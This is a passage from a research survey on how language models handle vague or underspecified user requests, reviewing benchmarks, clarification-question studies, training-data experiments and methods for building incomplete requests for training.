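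The tasks are harder than a random sample of real requests. The researchers had a model revise each draft until an agent failed, then kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Two experts checked that each requirement was discoverable and reflected what users generally expect, but the results include no pass rate for people. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions.

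OpenAI has released several models since this test, and they may score above 48.3%. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both scored below the older GPT-5.

### Hints and implied requests

Recent studies in this area concentrate on hints. None tests stock forms such as "Could you translate this?", which seem to cause models little trouble. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) places the same Korean sentence in two situations. "It's nice outside" is an answer if a wife has asked about the weather, but if she says it on a free weekend to a husband who won't leave the sofa, she is suggesting that they go out.

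Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, did best of the 12 models, scoring 71.94% on multiple-choice questions, below the human score. Most of the others did significantly worse on the indirect meaning than on the direct one. All the models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly useful as history.

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, looked at messages that people might send to a chatbot. They sorted them into three classes by what the user implies:

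- **Information-seeking:** the user wants to know something, as when "Will it rain tomorrow?" comes from someone planning their day.
- **Direction-seeking:** the user wants guidance, as in "I don't know how to start this assignment".
- **Expressive:** the user is conveying a feeling, as in "That was surprisingly fun".

Larger models' interpretations matched people's more closely than smaller models' did. Hota and Jokinen then had models answer the messages either normally or with instructions that drew attention to the implied meaning. People rated the second set of answers as more relevant and of higher quality, and a new group of participants preferred them in direct comparisons. Some of this gain may have come from giving the models more guidance, and Hota and Jokinen don't treat it as a pure measure of how well models understand implicature.

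The most recent evidence comes from *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 400 researcher-written requests for help that hint at restrictions on the user's options without stating them. In one, a girl in Afghanistan watches her twin brother leave for school each morning but doesn't explain that girls over twelve can't attend. People who knew the regions checked 200 of the messages and correctly recognised the situation in 94.5% of them.

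A Gemini model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on whether they showed an understanding of the situation and on whether the user could act on the advice:

| Model | Understands the situation | Advice the user can act on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 |

As with the impossible plans, models recognised more than they acted on. All 15 scored higher for understanding than for usable advice, although the gap was small for GPT-6.1-Sol. Safety scores were lower still, and no model averaged more than 3.08 out of 5 for avoiding advice that could lead to physical harm or to punishment by family, employers or the community.

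Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote the messages by hand because leading models couldn't do it well. In their trials, the models stated the restriction outright, hid it so thoroughly that nobody could infer it, or described the situation as an outsider would. The trials were informal and concerned unusually difficult circumstances, but they are direct evidence that models have trouble writing requests that leave out information a reader can still infer, even when that is the aim.

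### Short requests to coding agents

Programmers often give coding agents much less information than the standard benchmarks do. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real coding-agent sessions with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.4 labelled the kinds of information in each text. For bugs, the labels were the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and anything else. For new features, they were the feature, the motivation and anything else.

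In 88% of the real requests, users described only the problem or feature, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were as sparse. The real requests were also mostly casual (87%), while the benchmark tasks were mostly formal (94%).

This comparison shows a gap between two kinds of human writing and doesn't involve synthetic prompts. The benchmark texts are GitHub issues, which people write to report bugs or propose features, and the benchmarks' makers selected them for testing. People who post issues are addressing strangers, while someone typing to an agent in their own project may feel that much of the background is obvious.

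To measure the effect on agents, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the real requests. They removed most kinds of information and had GPT-5.4 make the wording casual, leaving code and error messages intact. Seven models then attempted both versions, with three runs each. The table shows the percentage of tasks they solved.

| Model | Original text | As users would put it | Change (points) |
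|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

The average fall was 6.4 points (9.1 for bugs and 3.7 for features). Most models also took slightly more steps on the sparse versions, so they seem to have searched for the missing information but not always found it.

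Further tests on the four DeepSeek and MiMo models changed one thing at a time. Casual wording alone made no significant difference for any of them. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and the extras from bug reports lowered scores by only 1.8 points on average. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0 points, a significant drop for all four models. For feature requests, leaving out the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

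Only 5% of real requests stated the desired behaviour or the motivation. Given a bug report such as "The export drops the last row when the file is empty", an agent can find the fault in the code but may not be able to tell whether an empty file should produce an empty export or an error message.

The experiment may overstate what users lose by omitting the desired behaviour. Programmers may state it only when it isn't obvious, since someone who reports a crash rarely needs to add that the program shouldn't crash. The experiment removed this information whether it was obvious or not. It also used only tasks whose original text contained every kind of information, and people may write such thorough reports because the details matter.

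Despite leaving so much out, the real requests averaged 1,427 characters, probably because many contained pasted code or error messages.

Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest coding models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the 6.4 points may not apply to them. The agents also couldn't ask questions, which is how a person would usually find out what an empty export should look like.

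### Details that arrive one message at a time

In a conversation, the user can supply missing details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tests whether models use them. It takes complete instructions for six kinds of task, including Python programming, database queries and maths problems, and splits each into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version begins with only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A simulated user then adds at most one fact per message, such as how many snowballs he can make in an hour.

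Jay's opening question left out the numbers needed to answer it, so a sensible assistant would ask for them or wait. Models tended instead to assume values and offer a full solution immediately. When the real numbers arrived, the models relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. Across 15 models from 2024 and 2025, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, average performance fell from 90% when the instruction was complete to 65% when it was split.

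The researchers also gave models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. The list contains the same rewording as the conversation, so if a model solves the task from the list but fails in the conversation, the gradual delivery must be the cause.

The loss in performance has two parts, which were measured by running each conversation many times. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell slightly and unreliability rose a great deal, so a model that could solve a problem from scattered details often failed on another attempt.

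Models tested in 2026 still perform worse when an instruction is split up. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports a September test of five models, in which splitting the instruction lowered performance by 13.7 points (a model labelled Luna) to 22.4 points (a Qwen model). GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 19.3 points. The size of the loss also depended on the task. In another September study, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), splitting factual questions lowered the average accuracy score of ten models by 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190, and letting the models look up documents didn't remove the gap.

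Some of the damage comes from the model's own earlier answers. When *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) deleted those answers from the conversation before each new reply, performance on split maths problems partly recovered. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7% by training it, among other things, to wait for the full instruction before answering.

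Real conversations can be harder for a model than these simulated ones, because a real user may not realise that anything is missing, whereas the simulated user always supplies every detail in the end. They can also be easier, because a real user would probably object at once to invented numbers, while the simulated user just continues with the next fact.

### Guess, state an assumption or ask

An assistant that can't infer a detail can guess silently, state an assumption and continue, or ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, published in October 2026, shows how often each happens with deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In the first part of the study, three junior academics used one of these agents for two weeks and reworded their questions whenever the answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing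 from the first. The academics had left out the scope of the question in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. GPT-5.4 mini classified each agent's behaviour as "unaware" if the agent answered as though nothing were missing, "assume" if it stated an assumption and continued, and "ask" if it asked the user instead of answering. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own. The table shows the results on ResearchQA, one of the three benchmarks, for questions with all the removable details taken out. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the agent's report covers the complete question.

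| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vague question | Unaware | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 0.840 | 0.334 | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 | 0.294 | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than the two smaller agents, but its rate depended on what was missing. It asked in 1.7% of cases when only the question's scope was missing, and in 9.5% when only the technical terms were replaced with vaguer words. On another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu-8B stated an assumption in about half of its reports on the vaguest questions, so behaviour also depends on the kind of question.

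One question asked about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with an inhaled drug. When the question left out the surgery, DR Tulu-8B wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. The report was a fair answer to the shorter question, but it would be of little use to a doctor treating a tonsil patient. Across the study, citations were about as accurate for vague questions as for complete ones, so checking the sources would not show a reader that a report was on the wrong subject.

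In three of the four kinds of vague question, reports with a stated assumption lost more points than reports in which the agent didn't notice the gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap lowers the score more whatever they do. A stated assumption also lets the user see the mistake, but the score doesn't measure that benefit.

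Other agents also rarely ask questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang et al., also October 2026) tested DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 models in four agent programs. On tasks with missing or ambiguous information, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs with a program called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. All four programs used the same models, so the software around a model strongly affects whether it asks.

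### When nobody could have guessed

Some failures in these tests are the fault of the test. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) makes this objection about coding benchmarks, which run hidden tests on an agent's code. A hidden test may call a new function by a name that appears nowhere in the task or the existing code. For example, one task in SWE-bench Pro requires a function called `get_best_parsable_locale`, so an agent could write a function that works and still fail because it chose a different name.

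The researchers identified such names automatically by looking for anything new that the reference solution defines and the hidden tests use, or the reverse. They found at least one in 66 of 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The proportion is probably lower across the whole benchmark, because they sampled only tasks that introduce new names. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after finding underspecified tasks and overly strict tests in it.

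Benchmark makers can add the missing names as hints, but revealing too much gives away part of the solution. Revealing only the names that appear in both the tests and the solution worked nearly as well as revealing much more. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the 131 tasks with these minimal hints and between 92 and 95 with fuller ones.

The objection applies only partly to *RealSWE*, although its tasks come from the two SWE-bench collections. The same hidden tests grade both versions of each task, so a name missing from both versions lowers both scores without changing the difference between them. But if the original text mentioned the name while describing the desired behaviour, removing that description also removed the only way to learn the name. Some of the 8.0-point difference may therefore come from missing names rather than from a failure to infer what the user wanted.

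The tests with human checks are less exposed to this problem. People agreed on the answers to the paired scenarios in *The Model Says Walk*, and people from the relevant regions recognised almost all the situations in *HearsayBench*. In the split-instruction experiment, the model receives every necessary detail before the conversation ends.

*AM-Bench*'s results are the most open to doubt, because its evaluator enforces constraints that the task no longer states. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with no stated constraints but succeeded in none, and that 0% success rate is a poor measure of how well they infer missing constraints.

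For gaps like these, a fairer test is whether the agent asks. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question an agent asked led to complete information, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with no stated goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% on tasks with no stated constraints. An agent can't easily continue without a goal, so it has a reason to ask, but it can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing.

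## Does the training data cause the failures?

Nobody has yet shown that models mishandle underspecified requests because their training data contains too few of them. The closest experiment found that people preferred an assistant trained on realistic user messages, but those messages differ from machine-written ones in many ways besides what they leave out. Other studies suggest that the responses in the training data, and the way developers judge those responses, also matter a lot.

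### Three possible causes

Suppose a user types "Write a cover letter" and gets a polished letter for a job that the assistant made up. The training data could have caused this if it had so few requests that left out such details that the model got little practice at detecting the omission.

The preference labels used in training after instruction tuning could also cause the failures. The people or models choosing between two responses usually see only the next reply, and a finished cover letter looks more useful than "Which job is it for?" because the benefit of asking comes later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. Such labels could teach a model this habit as easily with real requests as with synthetic ones.

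Evaluation is a third possible cause. Developers keep the data and methods that raise benchmark scores. If the benchmarks consist mostly of clear requests, training that helps with vague ones won't noticeably raise scores, and a model that asks more questions may even score lower. Benchmarks would then contribute to the failures indirectly, by influencing which requests and labels developers choose.

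All three causes would produce the same invented letter, so nobody can tell them apart by studying a finished model. They can also combine, since a model trained on vague requests answered with guesses would mostly learn to guess.

### An early clue from implicature

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) provides early evidence that the kind of tuning matters. Ruis, Khan and colleagues tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies a yes or a no. For example, answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. For most models, they checked whether the right ending ("which means no") got a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

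The table shows some of the scores, with and without five solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Tuning | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B | none | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot | conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 | one instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere Command 52B | a new instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
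| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | a new instruction for each example | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4 | a new instruction for each example | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Models without instruction tuning scored near 60% at best with no examples in the prompt. Tuning on research datasets, where every item shares one instruction, added little. The large gains came from models whose tuning data had a separate instruction for each item, and so a much wider variety of requests. The two Cohere models are the same size, so they make a fairer comparison than most. Tuning changed their scores very little with no examples in the prompt, but by about 10 points with five.

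The results link varied instructions to better understanding, but they don't show which property of the instructions helped. Real requests could explain the scores of OpenAI's models, since the company first tuned GPT-3 on prompts that customers had submitted. However, it hasn't published exactly how it tuned the models in this test, and some of them may also differ in size.

Models have since improved a lot. Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people when it reasoned step by step, and by 2026 the best models could recognise most of the far subtler hints in *HearsayBench*. Models now fail mainly by guessing without saying so or by not acting on what they have inferred, and a yes-or-no test of understanding doesn't measure either failure.

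### Practising with different simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) came closest to a causal test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user that each copy practised with. Every simulated user had up to five exchanges to pursue a goal summarised from WildChat conversations. The assistant couldn't see the goal and had to work from the user's messages. Two judge models that could see the goal scored each conversation, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

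The four simulated users all came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **Role-player:** the model follows instructions to act as a user and writes every message.
- **Role-player with a real opening:** the first message comes from WildChat, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-player with a real opening and a persona:** the model also gets a randomly chosen habit, such as impatience or careless typing.
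- **Learned user:** the first message is again real, and a version of the model fine-tuned on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations writes the rest.

For the human evaluation, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chatted with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. Ties counted as half a win.

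| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the learned user vs untrained original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned user vs trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with the role-player vs untrained original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Practising with the role-player therefore brought no detectable benefit, while practising with the learned user brought a modest one. The assistant that practised with the role-player seems to have adapted to an unusually easy partner. In simulated tests, it averaged 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player but 72.9 with the learned user. The assistant that practised with the learned user averaged 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the learned user. These results are good evidence that training on unrealistic user messages can leave an assistant worse with real people than it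 could have been.

It is much weaker evidence about underspecification. To see why, it helps to separate the effect of the opening message from that of later ones, which is possible with WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Each task has a checklist for judging the response, and the assistants met these shares of the checklist items:

| Practice partner | Checklist items met |
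|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-player | 53.6% |
| Role-player with a real opening | 56.6% |
| Role-player with a real opening and a persona | 57.7% |
| Learned user | 61.5% |

Replacing only the machine-written opening with a real one added 3.0 points, and the assistant trained with real openings won 55.2% of direct comparisons. Then replacing the role-played later messages with messages from the learned user added another 4.9 points, so more of the improvement came from the later messages than from the opening.

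Even the 3.0 points may not be due to missing information. The role-player had instructions to make "vague or incomplete demands" early in the conversation, so its openings may have left out as much as the real ones, or more. Suh and colleagues don't report measuring this. Real openings also contain pasted text, odd phrasing and other features that a role-player may not reproduce.

The pattern of gains isn't clear evidence of better handling of omissions either. The assistant trained with the learned user beat the one trained with the role-player by the most in creative writing (12.9 points), and there was no statistically significant difference between them in maths and coding. Participants in the human study often described its replies as personal or natural. Better style could explain much of its advantage, and the study doesn't report how often any assistant asked a clarifying question.

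Another result from the study supports using real messages. When the researchers trained the assistant on real WildChat conversations, one reply at a time and with no simulated user, it met 61.0% of the checklist items, about the same as with the learned user. This method suits WildBench, which also tests single replies to real conversations. But both successful methods relied on messages from real people, and a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain.

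The assistants in this experiment were small. A version of the experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter assistants gave the same ranking on WildBench, but larger models might already handle the behaviour that these assistants had to learn.

### Fine-tuning on real and synthetic requests

If synthetic requests did serious damage, models trained on them should perform worse than models trained on real ones. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on their Magpie data and on several older datasets. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, and on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a GPT model to judge how often the trained model's answers beat a reference model's.

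| Training set | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the responses | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, redone with Llama 3 | model | Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| UltraChat | model | ChatGPT | 208,000 | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| Evol-Instruct | model | ChatGPT | 143,000 | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| ShareGPT | people | ChatGPT | 112,000 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| WildChat | people | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.6% | 8.7% |
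| Magpie, unfiltered | model | Llama 3 8B | 300,000 | 22.0% | 15.8% |

Magpie's synthetic requests beat both sets of real ones, with fewer than half as many conversations as WildChat. Zhu and colleagues report that SynthQuestions, with a million synthetic requests, also beat WildChat, scoring 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.4% on Arena-Hard. These results are evidence against the idea that synthetic requests make a model worse in general. They don't show whether a lack of vague requests harms a model, because nobody has counted the vague requests in these sets, and unfiltered Magpie data may well contain many.

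The datasets also differ in their responses, so Magpie's advantage over WildChat could come from its responses rather than its requests. Among the sets with ChatGPT's responses, real requests from ShareGPT gave slightly better results than synthetic ones from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

Requests seem to matter when the same model writes the responses. Llama 3 8B wrote the responses for both Magpie and the new version of Self-Instruct, yet the model trained on Magpie scored three times as high on AlpacaEval 2. Magpie also had three times as many conversations, so Zhu and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized sets is a useful check. A model trained on 100,000 SynthQuestions requests, each based on an invented user and a web document, scored 15.6%, compared with about 11% when the model writing the requests was given only example requests. Inventing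 a situation evidently produced better training requests, at least by this measure, even though the requests then spelled the situation out.

A small set of demanding requests can also be effective training data. A model trained on the 29,000 real requests that passed Zhu and colleagues' strictest filter scored 16.8%, higher than one trained on all of WildChat. The researchers had replaced the original responses, so the new responses may account for some of this gain.

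### Why good scores reveal so little

A high score on Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval 2 is weak evidence that a model handles vague requests well. Arena-Hard's 500 requests come from a selection process that favours specific, complex problems. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions from real interactions and probably includes more incomplete ones, but its judge has no more information about what the user needed than the model does, so a confident guess can win. Malaviya and colleagues showed that extra context can reverse a judge's preference.

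Developers could miss even a large effect. If 5% of a benchmark's requests were underspecified and a new training set lowered a model's win rate on those by 20 points, the overall score would fall by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. Xu and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.5 points for their AlpacaEval 2 scores, so a developer could easily dismiss the drop as noise. If the same training set raised scores on clear requests by 2 points, the developer would probably adopt it.

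### The same requests with different responses

Feuer and Hegde kept WildChat's real requests and changed only the model that answered them, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six responding models. The trained model scored 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with responses from Command R+ and 41.0% with responses from Qwen2.5-72B, a difference of almost 28 points. Model size didn't explain the difference, since Command R+ was the largest of the six.

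The trained models closely copied their teachers' formatting, including bold text and bulleted lists. Feuer and Hegde also looked at the words a judge model used when it scored the trained models' answers on another benchmark. The judge used "comprehensive", "complete" and "detailed" more often for the model trained on Qwen's responses, and "lacks" and "concise" more often for one trained on responses from Llama 3.3 70B. A clarifying question has none of the qualities this judge praised. Feuer and Hegde then used Qwen's responses in their own training mixture. A benchmark can shape training data in this way without anyone deciding to discourage questions.

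That mixture beat models trained on Magpie and Tülu 3 data on average across nine benchmarks. Most of its requests came from WildChat, so WildChat probably did poorly in Xu and colleagues' comparison largely because its responses were older. But this mixture and Tülu 3 both combine WildChat with other data, so the result isn't clear evidence that real requests work better.

On GPQA, a test with fixed answers, the six models in the main comparison scored between 0.28 and 0.31. The responding model mattered most on tests where a judge compared open-ended answers, and style and completeness can sway those judgments.

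### Judging a response by what comes next

Zhang and colleagues changed the labels instead. They used factual questions for which different people had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one that a particular user wanted. To score a clarifying question, they let a simulated version of each user reply to it and had a model give its final answer. With k users, the score was

score = (number of users who got the answer they wanted) ÷ k.

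A direct answer was scored the same way, except that every user received the same answer. Ties were labelled in favour of the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary reward model, which is trained to predict which response people prefer. That model scored the clarifying question alone. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for how well the final answers matched what users wanted. F1 penalises both wrong answers and missing ones.

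| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on later-turn scores | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring questions by the later turns they led to improved F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over scoring the questions alone. However, the later-turn method also used the correct answers, which the ordinary reward model didn't have, so the gain combines the effect of looking ahead with the effect of knowing what each user wanted.

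All the models in the last three rows ask a question every time, so the comparison doesn't test the original speculation that single-turn labels teach models not to ask. It does show that later-turn labels teach models to ask *better* questions.

Another version of the system could choose between asking and answering. After training on later-turn labels, the Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time, up from 12%, and its F1 score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. This shows that labels can change how often a model asks. But the model learned little about when a question was ambiguous, since its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. There was also no version of this system trained on single-turn labels to compare it with.

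The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Asking for clarification improved scores even on unambiguous questions, where Llama 2's F1 rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3. GPT-4 played the users and knew the answer each one wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can hint at the answer without stating it. Real users who ask a factual question usually can't give such hints.

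### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only the share of underspecified requests. An experiment that did could start with 100,000 tasks whose relevant details are all recorded. Each task would have two versions, a complete one and one that leaves out something a good response depends on. Researchers would build several training sets from the same tasks, using the incomplete version for 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of them. The sets would have the same size and topics, and one model would write all the responses.

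A responding model with no special instructions would probably guess at most missing details. The researchers should therefore build the series twice, once with ordinary responses and once with responses that ask about missing details or state an assumption. They would train the same base model on every set, repeating each run to allow for chance differences.

For the test, real people would write down what they need before typing a request. The researchers would measure how often each trained model asks a question when it should, how often it asks needlessly, and whether the finished conversation meets the needs people wrote down. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in useful questions from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 incomplete requests per model.

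If results improved in both series as the share of incomplete requests rose, the requests themselves would matter. If results improved only in the series with careful responses, adding incomplete requests with ordinary answers would not help. If results improved in neither, labels or the model's basic ability would be more likely explanations for the failures.

A follow-up could test the labels using one of the trained models and a fixed set of response pairs, each with a direct answer and a clarifying question. One group of judges would label the pairs after seeing only the two replies, and another after seeing how each conversation turned out. Training the model separately on each set of labels would show whether judging single replies makes it stop asking clarifying questions.

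The influence of benchmarks is harder to test because it works through developers' decisions. Researchers could still train models on existing datasets and score them on two benchmarks, one with clear requests and one with incomplete requests from users whose needs are known. If the datasets ranked in the same order on both, choosing data by the benchmark with clear requests would do little harm to users who make incomplete ones.

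## How can such requests be added to training data?

Developers can delete details from complete requests, train a model to write requests as real users do, have the assistant practise with simulated users who withhold information, or use requests from real logs. Only the logs contain real users' omissions, but they don't record what those users needed. Whatever the method, each request needs a good reply, or the assistant will mostly learn to guess.

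### Infer, assume, offer or ask

Suppose a user sends a CV and types "Write a cover letter" without naming the job. The assistant can deal with the gaps in four ways:

- **Infer:** take the applicant's name and experience from the CV and use a professional tone, without comment.
- **State an assumption:** write a letter for a job like the applicant's current one, and mention this at the top.
- **Offer alternatives:** draft two short openings, one for a similar job and one for a change of career.
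- **Ask:** find out which job the letter is for before writing it.

Whether to guess or ask depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how bad a wrong guess would be. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a question takes one. If p is the probability that the guess is wrong, guessing wastes 10p minutes on average, so asking saves time when p is above 10%. At 30%, guessing wastes 3 minutes on average, so asking is better. At 5%, it wastes half a minute, so guessing is better.

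Stating an assumption can beat both, because the user may spot a wrong guess before reading any further. If this cuts the cost of a wrong guess from ten minutes to four, and reading the assumption takes six seconds, the average costs in minutes are:

| Chance of a wrong guess | Guess silently | State an assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

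The figures in the table are for a user whose answer removes all doubt. A user with a latent preference may not know whether they want a formal letter or a warm one until they see a draft. If asking lowers the chance of a wrong guess only from 30% to 25%, the question takes a minute of the user's time and saves half a minute on average. Showing this user two short samples would probably help more than asking.

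For agents, the damage a mistake could do can outweigh everything else. If deleting a folder has a 1% chance of destroying ten hours of work, going ahead loses six minutes of work on average, so a one-minute question is worth asking even though the agent's guess is almost certainly right.

Herlihy and colleagues compared some of these responses in a test where GPT-4 recommended films to a simulated user. They scored each film by the share of the user's preferences it met, then averaged the scores over all the recommended films. Asking up to three questions scored zero in the first turn but led to much better recommendations in the second, especially for the vaguest requests. Offering options for different tastes scored lower than answering directly. That result depends on the scoring, though, because a list with one perfect film and three poor ones gets a low average even if the user picks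 the perfect one.

Replies that asked questions were also the shortest. When a request was very vague, GPT-4's direct answers were the longest of all, padded with explanations and recommendations. But this comparison counted only the words the user had to read and left out the effort of answering the questions.

### What developers' guidance recommends

Published guidance from AI companies recommends asking clarifying questions in some cases but doesn't set a threshold for when to ask. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included this guideline in early 2025: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

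The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and finds that it has deleted all the files. To avoid such mistakes, a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

OpenAI replaced that text on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

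If every vague request in the training data comes without conversation history, the model gets no practice at looking there for the answer before asking the user. For example, an assistant that remembers which job the user was discussing yesterday shouldn't ask about it today.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", and most of it describes factors for Claude models to weigh. That approach suits the choice between asking and answering, because a rule such as "always ask about missing details" would be wrong whenever a guess is safe. But a model has to learn that judgement, and the examples it trains on will strongly influence how readily it asks.

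### Deleting details from complete requests

The simplest way to make an underspecified request is to start with a complete one and remove something. Herlihy and colleagues made their test requests for films, gifts and house plants this way. Their masking algorithm has three steps:

1. Fill in a template that has one sentence for each of four attributes. For a film, these are the genre, the release date, the audience and the running time.
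2. Choose at random how many attributes to delete, and which ones.
3. Keep the opening sentence, which asks for a recommendation, and add the remaining sentences in random order.

The researchers didn't train a model on these requests, although they suspect that fine-tuning data contains too many well-specified ones.

The main advantage of deletion for training is that the complete request remains as a record of what the user wants. A developer can check whether a clarifying question is about the deleted detail, have a simulated user answer it from the record, and judge the final response against the complete request.

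The developer must also replace the original response unless the missing details can be inferred from context. Suppose the complete request was for a cover letter for a nursing job in Leeds. If the developer deletes the job and the city but keeps the finished letter, the model learns to invent a job and a city.

Random deletion produces unrealistic omissions because it is equally likely to remove any attribute. For example, 80% of people who ask for a film might mention a genre, and 5% a running time. Random deletion that keeps each attribute half the time would omit the genre from 50% of the requests instead of 20%, and the running time from 50% instead of 95%. The training data would then contain too many requests for a 90-minute film with no genre given, and too few for a comedy with no length given.

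Developers can correct this by deleting each kind of detail as often as real users omit it, much as Kim and colleagues did when they rewrote coding tasks to match real requests. However, omissions go together, since someone in a hurry may leave out everything at once, and deleting each kind of detail separately would not reproduce these combinations. Developers could preserve them by copying the whole pattern of omissions from a randomly chosen real request.

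Even at realistic rates, deletion leaves the remaining words unchanged, so Herlihy and colleagues' masked requests are still stiff, complete sentences. The algorithm also can't turn a direct request into a hint. Other methods are better suited to producing indirect requests.

### Learning from how users write

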